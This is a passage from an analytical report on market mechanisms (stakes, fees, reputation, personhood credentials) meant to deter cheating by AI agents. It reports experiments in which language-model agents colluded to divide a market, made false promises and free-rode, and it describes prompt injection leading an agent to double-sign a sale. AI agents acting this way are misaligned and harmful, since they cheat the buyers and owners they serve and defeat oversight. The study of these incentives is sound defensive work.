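In the running example, a seller paid in advance gains 80 by inventing an answer, and checks catch half of all invented answers. If a caught seller loses only its name, the name must be worth 160 to deter cheating. A newcomer that charges its cost of 80 instead of 100 gives up a profit of 20 on each job, so it needs eight jobs to pay these dues. Honest newcomers also give up 160. If the fee is held in escrow instead, the name has to be worth only 60, and three jobs are enough.

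Giving up profit costs a seller something only if it could have earned that profit elsewhere. Players in Friedman and Resnick's game have one partner per round, so a player cannot earn a normal income while paying dues. The owner of a software agent can rent another machine and have a copy do the eight jobs at cost while the original carries on as before. The owner gets back everything it spends and can build up a stock of names whose dues are already paid. To make a new name cost 160, the market would have to make newcomers lose money, for example by requiring them to sell eight jobs at 60 each. An honest newcomer would then need another eight jobs at the full price to break even.

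A newcomer also has nothing to lose. If a buyer pays it 60 in advance for its first job, it can invent the answer, keep the money and do the same again under another name. The dues must therefore be jobs on which cheating earns nothing. The market could give newcomers test jobs with known solutions and pay only for correct answers, but each test would cost 80 in computing and produce an answer that nobody needs.

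Like stakes, dues must grow with the number of jobs a seller has open. If a seller has ten open jobs, the name must be worth 800, which is the profit from 40 jobs, even if the market catches every cheat.

### Entry fees and permanent names

A market can collect the same dues openly by charging a fee for each new name. A fee of 160 has the same effect as eight jobs sold at a loss, without the wasted work. Friedman and Resnick first considered sharing the fees among the existing players, so that the average player would eventually get back what it had paid. But the payouts would encourage people to stay after they had lost interest in the market, and anyone who left early would lose money. In a market that cannot tell accounts apart, owners could also collect payouts on names they barely used.

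If the market keeps the fees, people who have little to gain from joining will stay away. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten rounds on average and so expect to earn about 10. A unit of money is worth 1 to a poor player and 0.01 to a wealthy one, so a wealthy player has to lose 100 to offset a gain of 1 from cheating. The fee has to be higher still, about 111, because there is a 10% chance that the player will leave before it needs a new name. No poor player would pay 111 to earn 10. Dues have a similar problem if some players gain much more from the market than others.

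Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote, as bonds that a central authority would confiscate after misconduct. They thought fees had the advantage of needing no such authority. A slashing contract can now replace that authority, but only for faults that someone can prove to a program. Fees and dues also deter faults that buyers can recognise but a program cannot, such as a careless translation, because the seller loses its investment when buyers stop hiring it.

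Friedman and Resnick favoured a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier* as the remedy. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for a particular market. To protect privacy, it signs the name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows who has received a name but not which name it is. People can still use ordinary names, but nobody trusts those names. Players with permanent names can then go back to cooperating with everyone who has not just cheated, so newcomers owe no dues and the poor are not shut out. However, the intermediary must recognise a person who applies twice, and open markets lack that check.

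### Why a better reputation can increase temptation

Every meeting in Friedman and Resnick's game is worth the same, so a player can never gain more than 1 by cheating. In a market for services, a good reputation attracts more business, which gives the seller more to steal. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this difference.

An agent's reputation in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The *level* measures how good its ratings are, and the *maturity* measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, this amount is proportional to the square root of level times maturity, so excellent ratings from very few customers attract little business.

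In each period, the agent either works honestly or commits a one-time theft. Honest work earns a fee, a share f of the business entrusted to the agent. The agent also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. Theft brings in a larger share θ of the business, after which the agent pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and continues from a *reset state* with low level and maturity.

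The choice depends on how much the agent values future income. If β is its *discount factor*, a payment of 1 in the next period is worth β today. When β is 0.9, income ten periods away is worth about 35% of its face value.

Suppose that the market does not use stakes and that reputations change very slowly. For each unit of business, an honest agent earns f in every period, which is worth f ÷ (1 − β) today. A thief takes θ once. More business therefore increases the temptation to steal if

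θ × (1 − β) > f.

In Gatta and colleagues' example, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. At a discount factor of 0.90, the left side is 0.07, so temptation rises with reputation, but at 0.95 it is 0.035, so temptation falls as reputation grows.

Using sums of money in the same proportions as the example, suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles 1,000 per period, a new name attracts 10, and re-entering the market costs 50. The table shows what each choice is worth today.

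| Discount factor | Business per period | Honest work | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 120 | 95 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 600 | 655 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 240 | 101 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 661 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the smaller agent stays honest because re-entry would cost it much of what it could steal. Once an agent handles more than about 446 per period, it gains more from theft than from honest work. Customers who look for the longest and best record would then be hiring the agents with the most to gain by stealing from them.

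A market could limit every agent to 446 of business, but this would cut its best agents' income by more than half. Reducing the share that a thief can take would be less disruptive. If partial escrow lowered that share from 70% to 64%, even the agent with 1,000 of business would do better to stay honest.

The simple condition is exact only if reputations never change. When Gatta and colleagues let reputations change faster, the boundary between honesty and theft moved away from the formula's prediction, and temptation no longer rose steadily for agents with low ratings.

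### How large a stake prevents theft?

Gatta and colleagues divided the possible reputations into a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities and calculated the best choice at each point. Theft was generally the best choice at a smaller share of points when the thief had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old identity and part of its record. The share was also smaller when agents were more patient and when locking up a stake cost less.

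The table gives the shares, calculated from the model's formulas, for the limiting case in which reputations do not change. The discount factor is 0.9, and locking up a stake costs 3% of its value per period.

| Stake as a share of business | Theft is best: new identity | Theft is best: old identity kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% of states | 96% of states |
| 5% | 17% | 96% |
| 10% | 0% | 95% |
| 30% | 0% | 90% |
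| 61% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of possible reputations, not of agents. If most agents in a market had long, good records, theft could be the best choice for far more than 48% of them.

If a thief has to start again, a stake of about 8% of its business is enough to remove the temptation in every case, because the thief also loses the income its reputation would have earned. If the thief keeps its identity, then in the limiting case the theft doesn't affect its reputation, just as one bad review among millions wouldn't. Only the stake then deters theft, so it must be as large as it would be for an agent that gives no thought to the future.

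In the model, a new identity makes theft less attractive because thieves cannot choose between their old name and a new one. A real thief would use whichever name was worth more. To deter that thief, the market has to warn buyers about the old name and also start new names with a reputation near the bottom, which is another way of charging dues.

The 8% figure is probably too low for a real market. It assumes that reputations never change, so a thief that returns under a new name stays at the bottom forever, but a real thief might win back its customers within weeks. It also leaves out the cost of keeping a reputation. In the example with 1,000 of business, an agent would have to spend 125 per period on quality to keep perfect ratings, but it earns only 60 in fees. It would do better to let its ratings slip, so a top reputation is worth less to an honest agent than the formula suggests.

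Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. Locking up capital makes each unit of business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to attract more business by doing good work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that never steals, a higher stake never increases the best level of effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Effort also tends to fall as ratings improve, because further improvement brings less gain. It tends to rise with maturity, because good ratings attract more business when more evidence supports them.

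### When locked capital weakens the stake

Adding 100 to the required stake costs a thief 100 once, but it costs an honest agent, in every period, whatever that money could have earned elsewhere. If locking up one unit for one period costs a, and β is the discount factor, an agent that stays honest forever bears a cost with a present value of 100 × a ÷ (1 − β). This exceeds the thief's cost when a is greater than 1 − β. At a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the honest agent's cost is 50 if a is 0.025 and 150 if a is 0.075.

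Gatta and colleagues compare these two costs in an example with a fee of 10% and a thief that can take 99% of the business entrusted to it. For an agent with 1,000 of business, leaving aside the cost of re-entry and the small value of a new name, the choices are worth:

| Stake | Cost of locking it up, per period | Honest work | Theft | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 990 | 1,010 |
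| 300 | 2.5% | 1,850 | 690 | 1,160 |
| 300 | 7.5% | 1,550 | 690 | 860 |

When capital is expensive, the stake makes theft more tempting relative to honesty, but honesty is still worth more than twice as much as theft. Gatta and colleagues found that, when reputations do not change, a larger stake never increases the share of states in which theft is the best choice.

This follows from their assumption that a is smaller than f. Staking can backfire only if a is larger than 1 − β, and in that case f is too. Suppose the stake is a share k of the agent's business. For each unit of business, honest work is worth (f − a × k) ÷ (1 − β), which is always more than 1 − k. A thief takes at most the whole unit and loses its stake, so the theft itself brings in at most 1 − k. An agent with an established reputation therefore has no reason to steal, however much its capital costs. Agents with hardly more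 business than a newcomer may still steal because they have little to lose, but a larger stake also reduces how many of them do.

The guarantee no longer holds if locking up capital costs more than the fee. Honest agents could then lose money on their stakes. Gatta and colleagues suggest that very large stakes might then make theft more common, but leave this to future work. The running example is far from this point, since interest on a 14-day lock takes only about 1.5% of the seller's profit. A market can lower the cost of locking up capital by paying interest on stakes or by accepting stakes in an asset that has few other uses.

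### A second name in reserve

The model leaves out chance. Ratings follow exactly from the quality of the work, so honest agents never receive an undeserved bad review, and every thief loses its stake and its reputation. If half of all thefts went unnoticed, half of the thieves would keep both. Doubling the stake would restore the expected loss from slashing but not the expected loss of future business. Gatta and colleagues also have no data from real markets, so their figures illustrate how the incentives work but are not estimates of how many agents would steal.

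The model's more serious limit for a market with cheap identities is that it gives the agent only one identity at a time. A principal with several can build a new reputation before destroying the old one. For the agent with 1,000 of business, a discount factor of 0.9 and a stake of 10%, which is enough to prevent all theft in the limiting case, honest work is worth 570. Suppose its owner can handle only 1,000 of business at a time but has a second name with an equally good record. The owner can steal 700 under the first name, lose the stake of 100 and work honestly under the second. This is worth 600 now and 513 from later work, or 1,113 in total. The theft therefore pays unless the second name cost more than 543 to build, and an owner who can trade with itself and rate its own work may be able to build one for much less.

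## Do AI agents respond to the threat of a penalty?

All the stakes so far were calculated on the assumption that someone compares the profit from cheating with the loss. An owner who steals under one name and then works honestly under another has made that comparison. When a language-model agent runs the account, it is less clear who makes it. The agent decides whether to do the computation or invent an answer, but it has no money of its own, and the stake belongs to the owner.

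### Three ways a penalty can change behaviour

*The owner can choose a safer agent.* Suppose an agent is paid in advance and invents an answer whenever a computation fails, which happens on 5% of jobs. With 160 at stake per job and a detection rate of one half, each invented answer costs the owner 80 on average. That is 4 per job across all jobs, so the owner gains by paying up to that much per job for a more reliable model or an extra check. This works even if the agent does not know that the stake exists, as long as the owner watches the losses and has a better option available.

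*The agent can reason about the penalty.* If its instructions describe the stake and tell it to maximise profit, it may work out that inventing answers is unprofitable. Its response then depends on the wording of the instructions and on how well it does the calculation. Stating a penalty can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of day-care centres in which a fine for late pickups led to more of them, because parents treated the fine as a price. An agent that would have refused to invent an answer might invent one once its instructions put a price on doing so.

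If an agent's owner trains the model on its earnings minus penalties, behaviour that loses money becomes less common. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes such penalties for agents that learn from rewards. For language-model agents, it mostly proposes restrictions, such as taking away tools, shared memory or access to the market. Training on earnings also rewards an agent for not getting caught. If the checks always miss one kind of invented answer, the trained agent will produce more of them.

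Experiments have so far mostly tested the agent's own reasoning. The researchers leave the model's training alone, and no owner loses any money.

### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of written rules with enforced penalties. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The price of each product fell as the firms made more of it. They could earn more by dividing the market, with each making mostly a different product.

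One group of firms had no rule against this. In the second group, a written rule forbade coordination and market division, and warned that decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm temporarily.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The collusion score ranges from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

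| | No rule | Written rule only | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The score was 1.2 points lower, or about 1.2 standard deviations, under enforced penalties than under the written rule, and it fell in all six pairs. The written rule had no consistent effect. It lowered the score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

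The threat alone was rarely enough to deter firms. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, almost five per run. Agents seem to have adjusted after warnings and fines, whereas a stake is supposed to deter the first offence. A seller that plans to cheat once and leave would have no chance to learn from a fine.

Part of the improvement could also come from repeated advice rather than the fines. Firms in the third group received a notice every round that gave their current status and told them to diversify their production, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no test of these notices without fines. The program also looked for the same patterns that the collusion score measures, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting output. Average profits fell by 16% compared with no rule, which suggests that competition did increase, though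 the fines themselves contributed to the fall.

### Punishment in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The group does best if everyone gives, but each player does best by keeping its own money. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager who could punish or reward the others.

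Groups of five agents each received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the shared pot returned 0.32 tokens to each member. An agent therefore ended the round with 13.6 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the punished agent. Making free-riding unprofitable took five of the manager's tokens per free rider, so the manager could deter at most two at once.

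Without a manager, Grok 3 agents gave something in 16% of cases and Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok rose to 100% and Qwen to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the manager was chosen. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages. Messages alone brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%, so the manager can account for little of the increase.

Groups that mixed models provide a better test, because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents gave something in at least 99% of decisions. Without one, that share was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the groups that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the group that did not. Enforcement seems to have mattered mainly in groups with an agent inclined to free-ride, although removing the manager also removed the manager's rewards.

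These numbers are rough. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five games of 20 rounds per condition and report no measure of variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave something in 96% of cases in one set of runs without messages or a manager, but in only 55.5% in another set under apparently the same conditions. The measure also counts a gift of one token as cooperation. Even with punishment, between 13% and 33% of Qwen's promises about how much it would give were false.

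Talk was less effective in another experiment. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Dante, which used language-model agents to repeat Elinor Ostrom's experiments on shared resources. The agents used the resource with full efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate.

Punishment can also reduce cooperation when the agents decide whom to punish. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four. After each round, a player could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. In comparable experiments with people, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

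In Teo's working draft, three of the mid-sized models tended to punish the players who had given the most, while the largest model leaned towards punishing those who had given the least. The wording used for the punishment, such as "fee" or "deduction", did not explain the pattern. The models were fairly small and older, so stronger ones may choose better whom to punish. A slashing contract that follows a fixed rule would avoid the problem, but a panel of language-model checkers with discretion over penalties might not.

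### Knowing about a penalty and acting on it

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about crime and punishment. *Law in Silico* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate people in several countries and found that crime fell as the simulated people expected harsher punishment. But the model was predicting how people behave, so the result does not show that the model would be deterred by a fine on its own account.

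The ten agents in *MemeEconomy* (2026) did not respond to the threat of a penalty. They competed for points by choosing content for online forums, and lost points when moderation removed a harmful post. They kept choosing harmful content at high rates whether or not they had been penalized in the previous round. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Gemma3-27B, which finished last, chose harmful content 91.7% of the time.

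A larger stake might not have helped these agents, since their behaviour was already unprofitable. In a real market, an owner could replace them, or run out of money and leave.

Better reasoning may not solve the problem. An agent that calculates more carefully may respond more to a large penalty, but it may also cheat more when the penalty is too small. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step became free riders in public-goods games.

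The size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it may also affect agents differently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) points out that research on human offenders finds the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. In the stake formula, the two are interchangeable. The market and public-goods experiments above do not report whether language-model agents also treat them that way.

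### From simulated fines to real deposits

None of these experiments let a punished agent return under a new name. The firms in the simulated market could not leave or be replaced, and the public-goods groups kept the same members. Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, which let them avoid future penalties but did not give them a new identity.

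An experiment on cheap identities could offer a fined seller a new account at prices rising from zero to more than 160. It could also test whether an agent with permission to open accounts discovers this option without being told. If it does, whitewashing could happen even when the agent's owner is honest.

Ruan and Zhang have planned a larger experiment for AgentCity, with 200 agents over 200 rounds and ten repetitions of each set-up. It would compare no rules, rules written in prompts, rules enforced by contracts, and contracts combined with economic penalties and human oversight. The April 2026 version of the paper reports no results. The experiment would simulate the human decisions with fixed rules, so it could not show whether real owners would respond to losing money.

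In the simulations, some language models change their behaviour when they lose points, but the evidence from real deposits is so far mostly about owners. Staking companies guard against double-signing, as one would expect of owners trying to avoid a penalty. Their validators, however, run conventional software that follows fixed rules. In agent markets, the part of ERC-8004 that allows for stakes was still unused when Xiong and colleagues examined it.

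### One faulty update, many slashed accounts

Human sellers make different mistakes at different times. Copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose 100 honest owners each run one account on the same model, and each account has a 2% chance per month of a fault that costs it 160. If the faults are independent, the market slashes about two accounts a month and almost never more than ten. If every fault comes from an update to the shared model, the market slashes no accounts in 49 months out of 50 and all 100 in the other. The average loss is 320 a month in both cases, but an insurer needs a reserve of about 1,600 in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

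Slow checks add to the damage. If an update spoils every answer from the agent that does 100 jobs a day, and the first complaint takes ten days to arrive, the agent will have delivered 1,000 bad answers by then. If the checks eventually catch half of them, its owner loses 80,000, or 40 days' profit. A warning within an hour would limit the loss to a few hundred.

The checkers may depend on the same model. Ruan and Zhang warn that a compromised model provider could affect all the agents that use it, including those that check one another's work by repeating it. They recommend using models from several providers. If two of three checkers receive a faulty update, they can also outvote the third and slash sellers whose answers were correct.

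A market could be lenient when many accounts fail together, for example by limiting the total penalty for one incident to 1,600. But a principal could then make up 100 answers at once through many accounts and blame an update, gaining 8,000 and losing at most 1,600. A penalty that rises with the number of simultaneous faults can instead be too harsh. Under Ethereum's correlation penalty, if accounts with 20% of all stake shared a fault, each would lose 60% of its balance, even if their owners had never met. Such a penalty would at least give owners a reason to avoid the most popular model.

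When several agents misbehave at once, the cause may be neither an accident nor an owner's plan. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues imposed no rule, half of the runs showed severe collusion, even though the instructions did not ask the firms to coordinate and they could not exchange messages.

Owners can limit their losses by updating one account first and waiting for its answers to pass the checks before updating the others. An owner who rents a model from a provider may not have enough control over the update to do this.

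### When a third party causes the fault

A language-model agent reads text from strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions meant to take control of it, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a buyer could send a document for translation with a hidden instruction to sign a second sale of a machine hour the agent has already sold. The second signature is valid, so the slashing contract has conclusive proof of equivocation, even though the owner never intended to cheat.

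Ruan and Zhang cite tests on the Agent Security Bench in which attacks on agents succeeded up to 84.3% of the time. This is a maximum from 2025, so it does not show how often a well-protected seller would fail today.

Rewards for reporting faults can make such attacks profitable. Suppose the agent has 900 at stake, an attempt costs the attacker 1 and succeeds 5% of the time, and the market pays 10% of the slashed stake to whoever reports the fault. The attacker collects an average reward of 4.5 per attempt. Even with no reward, a rival could make the agent lose 45 on average for every 1 the rival spent.

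The case for slashing the owner anyway is that intent is unobservable in the market, and the owner is the one who can choose a more resistant agent. Owners could also easily abuse an exception for manipulated agents when new identities are easy to create. An owner could send the malicious document from a second account, let the agent break its promise, and present the document as proof of innocence.

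A penalty improves security only if the agent's owner can reduce the risk. If even the best available agent gives in to 5% of attacks, a larger stake mainly increases the losses of honest sellers, while the attacker has nothing at stake.

The owner can prevent double sales without relying on the model. The agent can draft contracts while a separate, simpler program holds the private key and refuses to sign a second sale of the same hour. This program can compare two contracts, but it cannot tell whether an answer is invented, so the owner could still lose the stake if a prompt injection makes the agent fabricate its work.

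## Can tying agents to people, firms or machines restore the penalty?

An owner who has lost a stake can start again with a new key, which costs almost nothing. A market can make this harder by accepting only accounts tied to something the owner cannot easily replace, such as the owner's body, a legal name, a computer chip or an existing member's endorsement. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, argues that accountability fails today because nobody can trace authority from a human through an agent to the tools it uses.

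In the running example, with payment in advance, the threat of losing an identity can replace the stake only if a new identity costs at least 160.

| Account tied to | Who issues the tie | How the market ends it | What a second one takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | An organisation that checks whether each applicant is new | Bans the person's credential | Another person willing to lend or sell theirs |
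| A legal name | A verifier of passports or company papers | Bans the name | A new company or a hired front man |
| A chip | The manufacturer | Blocks the chip's key | Another machine, bought or rented |
| A sponsor | An existing member | Closes the account and takes the sponsor's stake | Another member willing to take the risk |

A banned owner who can obtain a second tie can also return.

### One person, a thousand agents

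*Proof of personhood* gives each human at most one credential. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls it a powerful defence for agent markets that can, for example, keep bots from draining schemes meant for people.

Even if each person can hold only one credential, an owner can lend it to a thousand agents, and each agent can truthfully prove that a human backs it. If each agent has its own account and the market forgives each account's first abandoned job, the owner can still abandon a thousand jobs without penalty.

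The market therefore has to keep its records by credential. Limiting each owner's exposure, meaning the total they could gain by cheating on all open jobs at once, works better than limiting accounts, because an honest owner with a large business may need many agents. If each credential allows ten open jobs, the owner can gain at most 800 at once, whether they use one agent or ten. Shared records also remove the advantage of keeping a second name in reserve, because a theft under one name also damages the other's record.

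### Counting accounts without naming the owner

Cryptography can enforce such a limit without telling the market who anyone is. When a person enrols, their phone picks a secret number s, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. To open account number i in a market, the phone computes

tag = hash(s, market, i).

It also produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the proof shows that s is on the list, that the tag was computed from s, and that i lies between 1 and the permitted number, such as 5. The market refuses any tag it has seen before, so nobody can open a sixth account. It does not learn which five tags belong together, and the tags are different in another market. To limit open jobs instead of accounts, the market can permit one job per tag and renew the permission when the job ends.

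This privacy also protects cheats, because a ban on one account doesn't affect the other four. The market could allow only one tag per person, shared by all their agents, but then everyone could see all of that person's business there. A more private method is to make sellers prove, before each job, that none of their five possible tags is on the ban list. The proof takes more computation as the list grows.

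For one kind of fault, the tags can expose the cheat automatically. Each time the phone uses a tag, it also publishes a point on the line

y = s + a × x,

where x comes from the message and the slope a comes from s and the tag. One point reveals nothing about s, but two points fix the line. If someone uses a tag twice and publishes the points (2, 13) and (5, 22), anyone can work out that the slope is 3 and s is 7. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic with remainders.) With s, the market can compute all five tags and ban them. Like the evidence for equivocation, this catches people who sign twice, but it cannot show that an answer is invented.

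If the issuer replaces the credential on a lost phone with one that has a fresh s, a banned person can report a loss and return without the ban. To prevent this, the issuer must be able to link the old credential to the new one and carry over any bans. Refusing replacements would be worse for honest people, since a thief could then keep a stolen credential for good.

### Free searches and five hundred hats

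World is a project that scans people's irises and issues them a credential called World ID. It launched a beta version of AgentKit on 17 March 2026, ForkLog reported. AgentKit lets people lend their World ID to software agents. According to Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, the owner has their irises scanned once by a device called an Orb, then registers a wallet address in a contract called AgentBook. The agent can then show that a unique human backs it without revealing who.

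The search service Exa uses this to ration free access. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, each verified human gets 100 free requests a month, shared across all the agents they back. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* says the service counts these requests against an anonymous number for each human. An agent that has used up the allowance or never registered can still pay through x402.

Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reported another trial, in which agents bought 500 hats on behalf of verified people. Each person could buy only one, however many agents they ran.

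The counting appears to work, but these trials did little to test it, because few people would bother to borrow a credential for some free searches or a hat. They would have a much stronger reason in a market where a borrowed credential lets a cheat take 80 at a time. If several services see the same anonymous number, they can also ban all of a person's agents at once, but they can then follow that person from one service to the next.

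Other registries, such as the one described in Base's *Agent registration*, let services recognise an agent and look up its reputation, but this does not show how many other agents its owner has.

### Idena's hired humans

The best evidence on borrowed credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give every human one account, one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers Idena until May 2022. Its unflattering findings are more credible because Nikulin is a founder of Idena.

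Every one to three weeks, all participants took a two-minute test at the same time. It had six puzzles, each made of pictures that told a story in one order but not in another. This is close to Douceur's simultaneous test, with human attention as the resource. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that a very quick person could pass the test for two accounts, or very rarely three. They report that no bots succeeded in creating accounts during the period, but image-reading software has improved a great deal since.

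Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Withdrawing the stake ended the account, and the owner then had to take part in at least three more tests to regain full status. The stake discouraged people from buying accounts, because a seller who still had the key could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the stake.

Operators got around this by paying people in local currency to take the tests, while controlling the keys themselves. One Russian operator said in 2020 that it had found more than 500 people, and an Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part.

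Hiring was cheap compared with the median reward for an account, which was $14 per test period. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median wages at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour of someone's time would have cost between $0.36 and $1.09. These estimates are based on local wages, not records of what operators paid.

In March 2021, Idena began letting operators run a pool of accounts on one machine if they declared the pool. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% to 61%, while the share run by their own holders fell from 62% to 27%.

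Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts acted together and passed money to the operator in ways that suggested the operator held the accounts' keys. Because transfers linked some of the pools, the researchers counted 23 separate operators. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The network then had roughly 15,000 accounts, so the 23 operators averaged about 260 each.

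Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most of the people in these pools did not understand what they had given up, partly because hardly anyone complained. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the transfers. Whether these people understood matters little for a penalty, though, because if a market bans one of these credentials, the ban falls on the person who took the test, and the operator hires someone else.

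A borrowed credential would have to cost 160 to deter the cheat in the running example. Idena's wages were far below that, though its participants might have asked for more if they had risked a lifetime ban. World ID credentials have also been sold outright, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite an allegation that the price was once $30.

Idena had more success with votes. Each declared pool had one vote, so by May 2022 the pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. Operators accepted this because a declared pool was much cheaper to run. An agent market could offer lower fees to owners who declare their fleets, and treat each fleet as one seller. But some owners would still hide part of what they own, as the operators with several pools did.

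### Rewards that favour many small stakes

In 2022, Idena began to reward stakes, but less than in proportion to their size. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed that an account's share of one reward fund should depend on its stake raised to the power of 0.9. The aim was to keep large holders from dominating the network and to make each account more expensive to sell.

In the proposal's model network, an account with 100,000 coins earns 1,680 coins per period. The same coins spread equally over a hundred accounts would earn about 2,640 in total. midenaio acknowledged that pools would gain from spreading their capital, but considered this good for security because every account would then have more to lose.

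This is a mixed result for reaching a principal. A reward that rises less than proportionally pays owners to hold more accounts, just as the squared penalty did, and they are limited only by how many people they can hire. A power of 0.5 would have made the problem worse. midenaio rejected it because it would favour pool owners too strongly, and settled on 0.9 as a compromise.

midenaio (2022), in *IIP-5*, extended the rule to the rewards for producing blocks. At that point, about 8,000 accounts stood behind some 40 machines. In a model based on one past period, the change raised the income of people running their own machines from 28,282 coins to 110,085 and cut that of the largest pools from 240,810 to 163,868. Much of the gain went to people who already had large stakes. The 25 solo accounts with more than 10,000 coins would have received about 43% of the solo income, while the 419 with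 the smallest stakes would have earned slightly less than before. These figures come from a model and do not show how operators responded.

### Surveillance, exclusion and the issuer

Someone whose iris scan is stolen cannot replace their irises as they could a password. World says it keeps only a code derived from the scan unless the person agrees to more, and tags can stop markets from tracing people. People must still trust whoever runs the enrolment, because a dishonest issuer could register invented people or turn real ones away.

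Accepting several issuers would reduce this power, but a person could then collect a credential from each. If three issuers do not compare their lists, one person can have three identities, and a banned person can return twice.

Personhood checks also exclude people who live far from a scanner or do not want to be scanned. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that, as such a network grows, people can lose any real choice about joining because those who stay out lose too much. Exa limits this problem by letting unverified agents pay instead. An agent market could similarly ask unverified sellers for the full stake of 160 and verified sellers for less. The discount would have to be small, since a cheat will pay up to the amount of the discount to borrow a credential.

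### Newcomers with a sponsor

Vouching can work without a central list of people. Prost describes a version for a scientific publishing network in which an existing member can activate a newcomer's account by locking up some of its own reputation for 52 weeks. The network destroys the locked reputation if, during that time, it punishes the newcomer for running fake accounts or colluding, or if the newcomer signs two conflicting events. Each member can vouch for at most five newcomers a year. For their first 26 weeks, newcomers can risk only a limited amount of reputation and cannot vouch for anyone.

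There is no entry fee, because fees exclude researchers with little money. Newcomers who know no member can join through an institution, a proof of personhood, or recognition of their work by at least two separate communities.

The yearly limit alone does not stop an attacker. One member could vouch for five accounts of its own, each of which could vouch for five more after 26 weeks, for a total of 31 accounts in just over half a year. Every sponsor must also lock up reputation, which slows the attacker because new accounts have to earn it first.

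Members could also sell their vouches. A cheat that keeps stealing until it is caught will almost certainly make its sponsor lose the stake, so a rational sponsor will charge at least what the stake is worth. In the running example, the sponsor's stake would therefore have to be worth 160, the same as the seller's own. Vouching has an advantage over a plain deposit only if sponsors know something about the newcomer. A sponsor who trusts an honest seller with no savings can let it in for free. But a patient cheat can behave well for 52 weeks, after which the sponsor's stake is no longer at risk.

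Prost has not built the system, and the size of the sponsor's stake is undecided. In simulations, a new account ranked at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher by starting again. Whether they would start again depends on how hard it is to find another sponsor, which the simulations did not test.

Proof of Humanity, another personhood system that Ohlhaver and colleagues describe, requires applicants to submit a video and a deposit and to have at least one verified member vouch for them. Over the next few days, any verified member can challenge the application and wins the deposit if an online court upholds the challenge. This gives members a reason to look for fakes, but people have still accused participants of running false profiles.

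### A chip as an identity

A chip with a key from its manufacturer can sign an *attestation*, a statement about which program it is running. A market can require an attestation from every seller, allow a fixed number of accounts per chip, and block the chip after a fault.

Banning a machine that costs 2,000 can hurt its owner less than taking a stake of 160, because the owner can still sell the machine outside the market. If it sells for 1,900, the owner loses only 100. A cheat that rents a cloud computer for 2 an hour loses even less, because it can move to another one, and the next customer to rent the blocked machine suffers the ban. The market could ask the cloud company to identify its customers, but it would then be relying on legal names instead of chips.

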